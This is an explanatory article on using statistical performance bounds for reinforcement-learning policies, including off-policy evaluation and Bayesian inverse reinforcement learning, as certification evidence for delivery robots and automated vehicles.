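# Statistical performance bounds on learned-reward policies as certification evidence for robots and vehicles

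## What are a learned reward, a performance bound and a safety case?

Some robots and automated vehicles choose their movements with a neural network that engineers trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Training pushes the network towards behaviour that earns a high score. For tasks such as driving or moving among pedestrians, developers sometimes infer the score from what people do or prefer, because they cannot write a good one themselves. Researchers can also put a statistical limit on how badly a trained network will perform, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. A maker may want to show such a limit to a regulator or a safety assessor as evidence that the machine is acceptably safe, but it is not obvious that the limit supports that conclusion.

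A useful example is a pavement delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries groceries to people's doors and must yield to pedestrians.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The delivery robot's policy takes in camera images and distance readings several times a second and outputs a speed and a turning rate. After each action the robot gets a reward, a single number. The return is the total reward over one run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis on statistical guarantees for policies, rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1.

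Two runs of the same policy give different returns because the pedestrians differ, so researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over all the runs a policy might make. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write this as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ is one run and G(τ) is its return. The average also covers different starting conditions, so J is defined only after someone specifies which streets, hours and crowds the runs come from.

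### Rewards written by engineers

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written reward for a robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot gains a little for progress towards its goal and loses a little for each step, for jerky steering and for intruding on people's personal space. A separate term covers yielding. When a person is within 1.5 metres, in the quarter-circle ahead, the robot gains up to 0.1 per step if it has almost stopped, and otherwise loses an amount that grows with its speed. It loses 50 points if a run ends with it driving into a person, and 9 if the run times out.

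On those two figures, one such collision weighs about as much as five or six timeouts. The team chose the weights to keep the terms in balance during training, not to reflect how harmful each outcome is. But a policy trained on the reward will still trade collisions against timeouts at roughly that rate.

Polite yielding is hard even to measure. Vaglio and colleagues counted how often a robot stood still while somebody was in front of it. A classical route planner did so 64.5% of the time and the team's own policy 32.4%. But the planner also ran out of time in 20.1% of its runs, against 0.7% for the policy, and the team suspects that some of its stops were freezing rather than yielding.

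Published rewards for driving have done worse. Knox and colleagues used nine of them, including one written for a racing game, to score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine scored the crashing car higher. The team also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would rank driving below staying parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as the team's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

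### Rewards learned from people

Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well, so in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) they proposed inferring one from demonstrations. Their method assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until no choice of weights leaves the demonstrator clearly ahead. If the weighted-sum assumption holds, some mixture of the resulting policies performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even though the method may never recover that reward.

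Demonstrations are no help where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it. For those cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned to give each moment a reward that would explain the choices. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of clips A and B, then

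P(a person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

When A's total is 2 points higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded answers as well as possible. For the delivery robot, one clip might show it waiting while a woman with a pram passes, and the other slipping through the gap ahead of her.

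Either method produces a learned reward, a scoring function inferred from human demonstrations or preferences instead of written by engineers. Its zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every moment's reward doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards before training on them. A return of 0.9 under a learned reward therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of injuries or near misses.

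Actual projects mix their sources. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) started from recordings of people steering robots by remote control around a university campus. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each of about 107,000 frames, such as whether the robot could turn left and whether it was in danger. The team turned the answers into rankings of possible movements and fitted a reward to the rankings. They did this partly to avoid hand-tuning a reward, which often takes repeated rounds of training and testing in the real world.

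A "preference" label doesn't always record a person's judgment, though. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward for a robot in crowds from compared pairs of trajectory segments. Fixed rules compared the segments, first by whether the robot hit anyone and then by how far it got, with an adjustment for time spent too close to people. Anyone who assesses a learned reward needs to know who or what supplied the labels.

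### What a confidence bound means

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot sends it out on 100 trial runs and it never fails to yield. The failure rate p is probably low, but 100 runs without a failure do not show that it is zero. A confidence bound gives an upper limit on p.

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

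p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 2.95% for n = 100. A robot with a higher failure rate than that would get through 100 runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. Medical statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the exact figures for smaller experiments: 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

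The 5% is the error level, usually written δ. If the procedure's assumptions hold, it gives a wrong limit in at most this share of repeated uses. The user chooses δ, and a smaller δ raises the limit. With δ = 1%, the same 100 clean runs give a limit of about 4.5%. Failures also raise the limit. At δ = 5%, one failure in the 100 runs raises it to about 4.7% by the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures.

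The assumption that test runs are independent needs particular scrutiny. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a "statistical certification protocol" for learned policies, meets it by drawing a fresh starting state and fresh random disturbances for every run, which is much easier in a simulator than on a pavement. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, shared operators or continuous operation. A hundred runs on one street on one dry morning contain far less information than the hundred independent runs assumed in the formula.

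The same method also bounds expected return. If each clean run has a return of 1 and each failed run a return of 0, the expected return is the success rate, so an upper limit of 2.95% on the failure rate is a lower limit of 97.05% on expected return. Returns that take values in between need other formulas. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the bound, a number computed from the test runs that lies below the policy's true mean return with probability at least 1 minus the chosen error level. Because real trials are expensive, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how far simulated runs can supplement them. High-confidence off-policy evaluation needs no runs of the new policy, because it reweights logged data from a different policy, a technique called importance sampling.

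### The same trials with a prior

For a posterior bound, the analyst instead starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates chosen before the trials. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the trial results, which gives a posterior distribution. The bound is the failure rate that has 95% of the posterior below it.

The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this uniform prior, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 2.92% for n = 100. Robotics researchers already use this prior to report results. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for instance, plots the resulting posterior for each robot's success rate.

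The confidence bound of 2.95% and the posterior bound of 2.92% are nearly equal, but they mean different things. With the posterior bound, an analyst who accepts the prior can say that there is a 95% probability that this robot's failure rate is below 2.92%. The confidence bound allows no such statement, because its 95% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. A certifier who reads 95% confidence in a particular bound as a 95% probability that the bound is true commits what *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the "fundamental confidence fallacy". The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

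The two approaches give different limits when the prior carries information. If the maker argues that earlier work on similar robots is worth 900 clean runs and adds those to the uniform prior, the limit after 100 real clean runs falls to about 0.30%. That is roughly the limit that 1,000 real clean runs would give with the uniform prior alone.

| Clean runs of this robot | 95% confidence bound | Posterior bound, uniform prior | Posterior bound, prior worth 900 clean runs |
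|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 0.32% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.31% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.92% | 0.30% |

The last column hardly changes because nearly all of the 0.30% was already there before the trials began. If the true failure rate were 2%, the bound in that column would be too low in almost every set of 100 trials, while the confidence bound would still be wrong at most 5% of the time.

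That doesn't rule out using a prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) defend informative priors for cases where no failures have been observed. They point out that a uniform prior puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd for most products. They want analysts to be candid about what they know and to report the whole distribution. There is also no single neutral prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, would give the delivery robot about 1.9% instead of 2.92%.

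A certifier needs to know where the 900 runs came from. If they were runs of this policy in these conditions, the maker could count them as trials and would not need a prior. If they came from last year's model or a simulator, using them as a prior assumes that they are as good as real runs of this policy, and someone has to defend that assumption. When the reward itself is unknown, someone must also defend the assumed model of how people's choices reflect what they want, such as the Bradley–Terry formula.

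### What a certifier needs to know

Certification evidence is whatever a maker gives a regulator or independent assessor to justify a claim about a product. For automated vehicles, this evidence is increasingly part of a safety case. The standard UL 4600, published in 2020, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" (quoted in Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). The argument has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

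A safety case, as Wagner and Carlan describe it, starts with a top-level claim. In their template, the claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The safety case divides this claim into narrower ones until evidence such as a test result or a hazard analysis supports each one directly. A stated rationale explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The reasoning is usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without proving it.

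A bound would sit near the bottom of such a structure, as evidence, and would need a rationale connecting it to a claim about harm. The delivery robot's certifier wants to know whether the maker can justify claiming that the robot will not injure people on this town's pavements, including in the rain and after dark. A bound on expected return concerns an average score. Suppose one robot scores 0.90 on every run. A second scores 0.91 on 99 runs out of 100 and 0 on the other, when it knocks somebody over. The second has the higher expected return, 0.901, and with enough data would also have the higher bound.

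The word "safe" can make some of this gap easy to miss. In Thomas's thesis, a learning method is safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy improves the return. Thomas notes that the formal definition of a good policy might favour behaviour that people like less. When the reward is learned, that definition is itself an estimate from a limited number of clips or demonstrations. A bound on the robot's average score could justify a claim about the people it meets only if further conditions hold for the reward, the data and the streets.

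## How can logged data bound the performance of a policy that has never been run?

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot has a year of logs from its current policy and has trained a new policy that it hopes is better. A trial of the new policy would give direct evidence, but it would also expose pedestrians to an unchecked robot. High-confidence off-policy evaluation instead uses the current policy's logs to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) developed it in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* for tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, where earlier methods gave estimates without a confidence bound. The policy that produced the logs is called the behaviour policy, π_b, and the new policy is called the evaluation policy, π_e.

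### Reweighting the old runs

For example, a run might consist of a single decision, in which a pedestrian steps out and the robot either yields, for a return of 1, or goes first, for a return of 0.2. The old policy yields half the time and the new one would yield 90% of the time, so the new policy's expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Reweighting the old logs can reproduce that figure. The new policy yields more often than the old one, so each logged yield gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each run in which the robot went first gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 100 logged runs split evenly between the two actions, the weighted average is (50 × 1.8 × 1 + 50 × 0.2 × 0.2)/100 = 0.92.

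A longer run has one such ratio per decision, and its weight is their product:

w(τ) = [π_e(a_1|s_1) / π_b(a_1|s_1)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

Here s_t is what the robot observed at step t, a_t is what it did, T is the number of steps, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a after observing s. The importance-weighted return, w(τ) × G(τ), is the weight times the run's actual return.

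On average this quantity equals the new policy's expected return. The probability of any run is a product of two things: the policy's choices and the world's responses, such as how the pedestrian moves. The world's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and only w(τ) remains. Averaging over runs from the old policy gives

E_b[w(τ)G(τ)] = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_e(τ)/P_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ P_e(τ)G(τ) = J(π_e).

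The maker therefore needs no model of pedestrians, but it must assume that the world still responds as it did in the logs, that no unlogged factor influenced both the old policy's choices and their results, and that each run's return is known.

### What the logs must contain

The formula divides by the probability that the old policy assigned to each action it took. A maker can record these probabilities if its software draws actions at random from a known distribution. If a human driver or remote operator chose the actions, the log has no probabilities, so someone has to estimate them.

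*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors in the estimated behaviour-policy probabilities affect interval coverage. In a simulated inventory-control task, the true behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 1/11, or about 0.091. With the correct probabilities, the paper's two methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value in 98% and 96% of 50 trials. Raising five of the probabilities supplied to the methods by 0.02 and lowering five others by the same amount reduced coverage to 84% and 82%.

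The logs also need examples of everything the new policy might do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this requirement covers only the situations the new policy would reach, which makes evaluating a given policy easier than finding the best one. But a new policy may still do things the old one never did, such as sometimes cutting across a cycle lane. Reweighting the logs cannot recover those runs, because the logs contain none of them.

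A lower bound on return remains valid despite this gap. The sum above omits the missing runs, and since returns are never negative, the omission can only make the total too small. A lower bound on that total is therefore also a lower bound on the true value. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix.

An upper limit on harm fails for the same reason. If the maker counts injuries per run and reweights those counts, the missing runs contribute no injuries. If every injury under the new policy happens in the cycle lane, the estimate will be zero however many logs the maker collects. It is safer to score each harmless run 1 and each harmful run 0, then bound the average score from below, because runs that the logs cannot represent then count as harmful. A policy that enters the cycle lane on 5% of its runs could never be certified as harmless on more than 95% of them.

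### From weighted returns to a bound

Call the weighted returns of n independent logged runs X_1 to X_n, and their average X̄. The simplest bound is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b is the largest value that a weighted return could take. For ordinary returns b is 1, and 100 runs at δ = 5% give a penalty of about 0.12. For weighted returns b can be enormous, and it enters the formula even if no logged run came anywhere near it.

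The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance of the weighted returns, s²:

J(π_e) ≥ X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b is now divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its effect fades faster as data accumulate. It can still dominate.

Thomas and colleagues got rid of b by capping. They replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself, so that Y_i is the smaller of X_i and c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is a lower limit on the real one too. With the same threshold for every run, their bound is

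J(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s_Y² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s_Y² are the average and variance of the capped values. A high threshold makes the last term large, just as a large b does. A low one throws away return that the new policy would really earn. The analyst also has to fix c before looking at the data that go into the bound, so the team used a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to compute the limit.

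Capping, like the treatment of missing actions, is suitable only for lower limits. In an upper limit on harm, it would reduce the contribution of harmful runs that were rare under the old policy but would be common under the new one.

### The two original experiments

The first test used mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues generated 100,000 runs of 20 steps with a mediocre policy, then bounded the performance of a policy derived from it by a training step. The weighted returns in the data averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although the largest possible was over a billion.

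| Method | 95% lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|
| Capped returns (the new bound) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Returns cannot fall below zero, so the Bernstein and Hoeffding lower limits, which are negative, are correct but useless. Anderson's bound is tighter because it depends on the largest value in the sample rather than the largest possible value, but it applies only if a single behaviour policy produced all the runs. The best threshold for the new bound was around 100. With 95,000 runs left after choosing it, the last term in the formula lowers the bound by only about 0.009.

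The second test used an advertising simulator fitted to real data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor and received a reward of 1 for each click. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged runs, the capped bound showed at 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

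The certified lower bound was 0.077, so the 2 million runs were enough to certify only about a twentieth of the real improvement. Another 3 million runs raised the bound to 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues note that the smaller certified gain might not have justified the cost of deployment.

A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day collects 2 million runs within a couple of weeks. A fleet of 100 delivery robots, each making 20 trips a day, would need almost three years to collect as many. A robot also has far more than two options and makes far more than 20 decisions per trip.

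### Long runs and deterministic controllers

The weight is a product, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the new policy can be twice as likely as the old one to take the chosen action at each step, the weight of a 20-step run can reach 2^20, or about 1.05 million. With a million runs and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's penalty is then about 1,280, even though performance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 would take about 660 trillion runs. A vehicle that makes 10 decisions a second makes 300 in half a minute, so even a ratio of 1.1 per step allows weights up to 1.1^300, about 2.6 × 10^12.

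Those are worst cases, and the capped bound doesn't depend on them directly. It depends more on how unequal the weights in the data are. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes as the number of runs of the new policy that would be about as informative as the logs. One formula for it is (Σw)²/Σw². If 999 runs have a weight of 1 and one run has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4.

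An artificial example shows how close the two policies have to be. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at each of 300 steps, and the new policy slightly favours one action. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives the following results.

| New policy's probability for the favoured action | Largest possible weight | Effective size of a million logged runs |
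|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.6 × 10^12 | about 50,000 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^23 | about 8 |
| 70% | 6.9 × 10^43 | below 1 |

The capped bound would still be informative at 55%, where the variance term would loosen it by only about 0.01, but it would be almost uninformative at 60%. The method can therefore certify small adjustments to a policy over long runs, but a thorough retraining may change the action probabilities by much more than this.

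Many robot controllers are deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same command. If the new policy is deterministic, a logged run gets a weight of zero when any of its actions differs from the new policy's choice. When speeds and turning rates are continuous, a logged run almost never matches the new policy exactly over 300 steps, so in practice all the weights are zero and the data support no positive lower bound.

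A deterministic old policy also causes problems, because its logs contain no information about actions that only the new policy would take. Suppose the new policy has a 90% probability of choosing the same action as the old one at each step. Every logged run then has a weight of 0.9^300, or about 2 × 10^−14, and the estimate is again close to zero.

A maker could prepare for this by adding randomness while it collects data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives the action probabilities that would make later estimates most accurate for recommender systems. Recommending an unsuitable film does little harm, but a robot that steers at random near pedestrians creates some of the risk its maker is trying to measure.

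### Choosing a policy and testing it

The 5% error level applies to one policy, chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound. Developers usually train many candidates and keep the best. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the old policy, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one will pass on average.

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) splits the logged runs into two sets. It searches one fifth of the runs for a single candidate policy that looks likely to pass, then tests that candidate once on the remaining four fifths. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The chance that it returns a policy that performs below the user's chosen floor is at most δ.

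This guarantee covers a single round. If each round has a 5% error level, the chance that at least one of ten successive releases falls below the floor could be as high as 50%. The version the team recommends for repeated use also keeps old test data for later rounds, to use the data more efficiently. After the first policy change, the test data have influenced which candidates are tested, so the strict guarantee no longer applies. The team expected the resulting error to be small compared with the caution built into the capped bound.

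The capped bound is very cautious. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, like that of weighted returns, a 95% capped bound was never wrong, although an error rate of 5% would have been acceptable. The team therefore tried two less cautious methods, Student's t-test and bootstrapping. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve. Bootstrapping draws about 2,000 new samples from the logged runs, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the limit.

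Bootstrapping approved better policies with as few as 50 runs, while the capped bound needed 900 on mountain car, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate policy. Every method made false approvals in under 0.6% of cases on mountain car and in none on the other two tasks. But both shortcuts rest on approximations that can fail in a finite sample, and the team calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe", so a certifier who receives a 95% limit needs to know which method produced it.

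### Later methods and what they assume

Most later work tries to get tighter bounds from less data, and each gain depends on an additional assumption. One approach is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run the new policy inside it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) repeats this on resampled logs and takes a low percentile of the results as the lower bound. The method uses no importance weights, so it still works when the new policy is deterministic or the old action probabilities are unknown.

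This method also assumes that the model is accurate where the new policy would go. Hanna and colleagues tested a type of model that could not represent the true dynamics of a simulated task in which an agent steers between cliffs. The lower bound on performance settled at the wrong value however much data they added. It was too low, which is harmless, but they warn that a wrong model can just as easily make it too high. They also derived a bound on the model's error, but it was too loose to subtract from the result.

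Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine a model with importance weights. Working backwards from the end of a run, their estimate at step t is

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)).

Here Q̂ is the model's prediction of the return still to come after a given action, V̂ is the average of that prediction over the new policy's choices, r_t is the reward received, and ρ_t is the ratio of action probabilities at that step. The formula leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. It uses the logs to correct the model's predictions. When those predictions are good, the bracketed term is small, so large weights multiply small numbers.

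If the action probabilities are known and the model is fitted on separate data, the estimate is right on average even when the model is poor. A poor model can still make the estimate extremely variable, and the variation caused by unpredictable pedestrians remains even with a perfect model. Jiang and Li write that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic for practical use, so practitioners use the bell-curve approximation instead.

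*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) accepts a small bias in exchange for lower variance, and often cuts mean squared error by orders of magnitude. Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimate and obtained tighter limits than with importance weights alone. They warn, however, that with few runs the estimate leans towards the old policy's performance, so the supposed lower limit may be too high if the new policy is worse.

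Value-function bounds use the Bellman equation instead of multiplying ratios. Under this equation, the return expected from now on must equal the next reward plus the return expected after it. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) collects all the candidate value functions that satisfy the equation on the logged data to within a statistical tolerance. The lowest and highest starting values among them are the lower and upper limits on the policy's performance.

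This needs no record of the old policy's probabilities, and the tolerance grows with the square of the effective horizon instead of exponentially. For 300 steps, that is a factor of 90,000 instead of 10^12. But the analyst has to assume that the true value function belongs to a chosen family of smooth functions. If pedestrians react abruptly to a small change in the robot's speed, the true value function may fall outside that family, and the limits are then no longer guaranteed to hold.

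All of these methods concern averages, whereas conformal prediction gives an interval for the return of a single run. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) predicts the return from the starting situation, measures how far the logged returns fall from the predictions, and uses a high quantile of those errors as the margin. Importance weights adjust the errors for the difference between the logged policy and the new one. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a thesis, describes the same idea for one-step decisions.

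If the weights are exact and the logs cover everything the new policy might do, a 95% interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the next run's return. Estimated weights lower this guarantee by half their average error, so an average error of 0.1 reduces it from 95% to 90%. Even at 95%, one run in twenty can fall outside the interval, and those runs could include every collision.

### Recent results on robot and driving data

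Many offline scores for robots and vehicles do not bound a policy's performance, because they measure only how closely it reproduces logged behaviour. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), the policy that best matched recorded driving had an average path error of 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for two policies trained in simulators. But it was the only one of the three that failed when they had to drive in a simulator.

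Better-designed scores can rank policies. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.87 between its error score and success in real robot manipulation trials, compared with −0.61 for the plain error. The score helps a developer choose between policies, but it does not bound how often the chosen policy will fail.

Mandyam and colleagues measured coverage and width on logs from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their method for average performance corrects model-generated runs with reweighted real ones. Its 95% interval contained the true value in 24 of 25 repetitions and was about 292 points wide on average, about 15% of the policy's true value of about 1,976. Their conformal method, which estimates performance from one given starting situation, produced intervals about 65 points wide and succeeded in 23 of 25 repetitions. Twenty-five repetitions are too few to establish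 that either method's true coverage is 95%.

In the same experiment, a doubly robust interval was 5.5 × 10^31 points wide because the fitted value function was poor. Adding model-generated runs to ordinary importance sampling without a correction nearly halved the interval's width, but the interval then missed the true value. The corrected method's interval was no narrower than that of ordinary importance sampling on this task. The team suggests computing both and using the narrower interval, but choosing after seeing the results can raise the error rate from 5% to as much as 10%.

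Evaluating a policy from logged data is harder in real traffic. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) used recorded drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to evaluate a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The behaviour policy was the human driver, whose steering and acceleration they reconstructed from the vehicle's path. Runs lasted up to eight seconds, or 80 steps, and the reward penalised leaving the road or overlapping another object.

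Step-by-step importance sampling and the doubly robust method both failed, with typical errors above 10 in every configuration. A penalty of 1 at every step would add up to just under 10 at the discount rate used. A third method was stable, with a typical error of about 0.04. It weights each observation by how often the two policies would reach that situation and take that action. This avoids the long product of ratios, but the method has to estimate those frequencies from a model. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so their results show how accurate the method's estimates were on these drives but give no coverage rate.

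Increasing the number of logged drives from 500 to 2,000 reduced the error by only about 6%, because human drivers rarely entered some of the situations that the new policy often reached. Adding 100 simulated runs of the new policy to 1,000 logged drives halved the error.

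## How can performance be bounded when the reward was inferred from people?

The methods for logged data need a known return for every logged run. If the delivery robot's reward was inferred from people's demonstrations or choices, its maker has only an estimate, and a bound computed from that estimate does not account for the chance that the estimate is wrong. To compute a posterior bound, an analyst considers many candidate rewards, gives each a probability based on how well it explains what people did, and calculates how the policy would score under each one. Brown and Niekum (2017) describe their method in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the first practical one of this kind.

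### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

Brown and Niekum build on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a candidate reward is a list of weights w. The analyst also needs a model of how someone with a given reward behaves. The usual choice is the softmax formula, under which people choose better actions more often:

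P(a | s, R) = exp(c × Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c × Q_R(s, b)).

Here Q_R(s, a) is the best return achievable under reward R after action a in situation s, and the sum runs over the available actions b. The confidence parameter c describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action, from random choice at c = 0 to nearly perfect choice when c is large. Multiplying the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under R, and Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over rewards.

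Suppose an operator is steering the delivery robot by remote control when a pedestrian steps out. The analyst initially considers two rewards equally likely. Under the "courteous" reward, yielding is worth 0.8 and going first 0.5. Under the "hurried" reward, yielding is worth 0.6 and going first 0.7. The operator yields. With c = 5, the formula gives that choice a probability of 82% under the courteous reward and 38% under the hurried one, so the probability of the courteous reward rises from 50% to 68%. With c = 50, a hurried operator would yield less than 1% of the time, so the same observation raises the probability of the courteous reward to over 99%. The analyst's choice of c therefore determines how much a single demonstration counts.

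Real problems have infinitely many possible weights, so the analyst samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. Every step requires solving the decision problem again under a new reward, because the formula needs Q_R. In their grid-world tests, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 100. Because neighbouring steps resemble each other, they kept only every 20th step of the rest.

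### The loss and its value at risk

Brown and Niekum bound a policy's loss, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the same reward:

loss(π, R) = J_R(π*_R) − J_R(π).

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward R, and π*_R is the best policy for R. Multiplying every weight by ten would multiply the loss by ten without changing which policy is best, so Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

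Each reward sampled from the posterior gives one loss for the policy. The value at risk at level α is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with posterior probability at least α. With α = 0.95, an analyst who accepts the prior and the softmax model can say there is a 95% probability that the policy's loss under the demonstrator's real reward is no larger than the value at risk.

In the pavement example, a robot that always yields loses nothing under the courteous reward and 0.1 under the hurried one. After one observed yield with c = 5, the hurried reward still has a probability of 32%, so the 95% value at risk is 0.1. Reducing the value at risk to zero would take four observed yields in total with c = 5, but only one with c = 50.

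The value at risk itself has to be estimated from a finite sample. With 1,000 sampled losses in ascending order, the obvious estimate is the 950th, but a fresh sample would give a slightly different number, and the estimate might be too low. The number of sampled losses below the true value at risk varies around 950 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. Brown and Niekum therefore move further up the list, to rank

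k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉ = ⌈950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5⌉ = 961.

N is the number of samples, z is the point below which 95% of a bell curve lies, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 961st smallest loss is the 95% confidence bound on the 95% value at risk.

The 95% level α concerns what the demonstrator wants, whereas the 95% confidence covers only sampling error in the computation. Drawing more samples reduces that error without adding any evidence about people. With 100,000 samples, for instance, the rank is 95,113, very close to the 95,000th. A certifier could easily mistake "95% confidence" on such a bound for a statement about the demonstrations. Even for the computation, the figure is approximate, because the formula assumes independent samples and a random walk produces correlated ones.

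### Grid worlds and a driving simulator

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain, whose rewards the learner had to infer. An agent that acted optimally under the true rewards supplied the demonstrations. One comparison used policies from Abbeel and Ng's method, for which Syed and Schapire had already derived a confidence bound.

| Demonstrations | Bound on 95% value at risk | Bound on 99% value at risk | Syed and Schapire's bound |
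|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

On average, the true loss was within the 95% bound in 98% of trials. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy can lose more than 10 in these worlds, because rewards differ by at most 1 per step and discounting makes an endless run count as ten steps. The older bound is therefore uninformative at all the sample sizes in the table.

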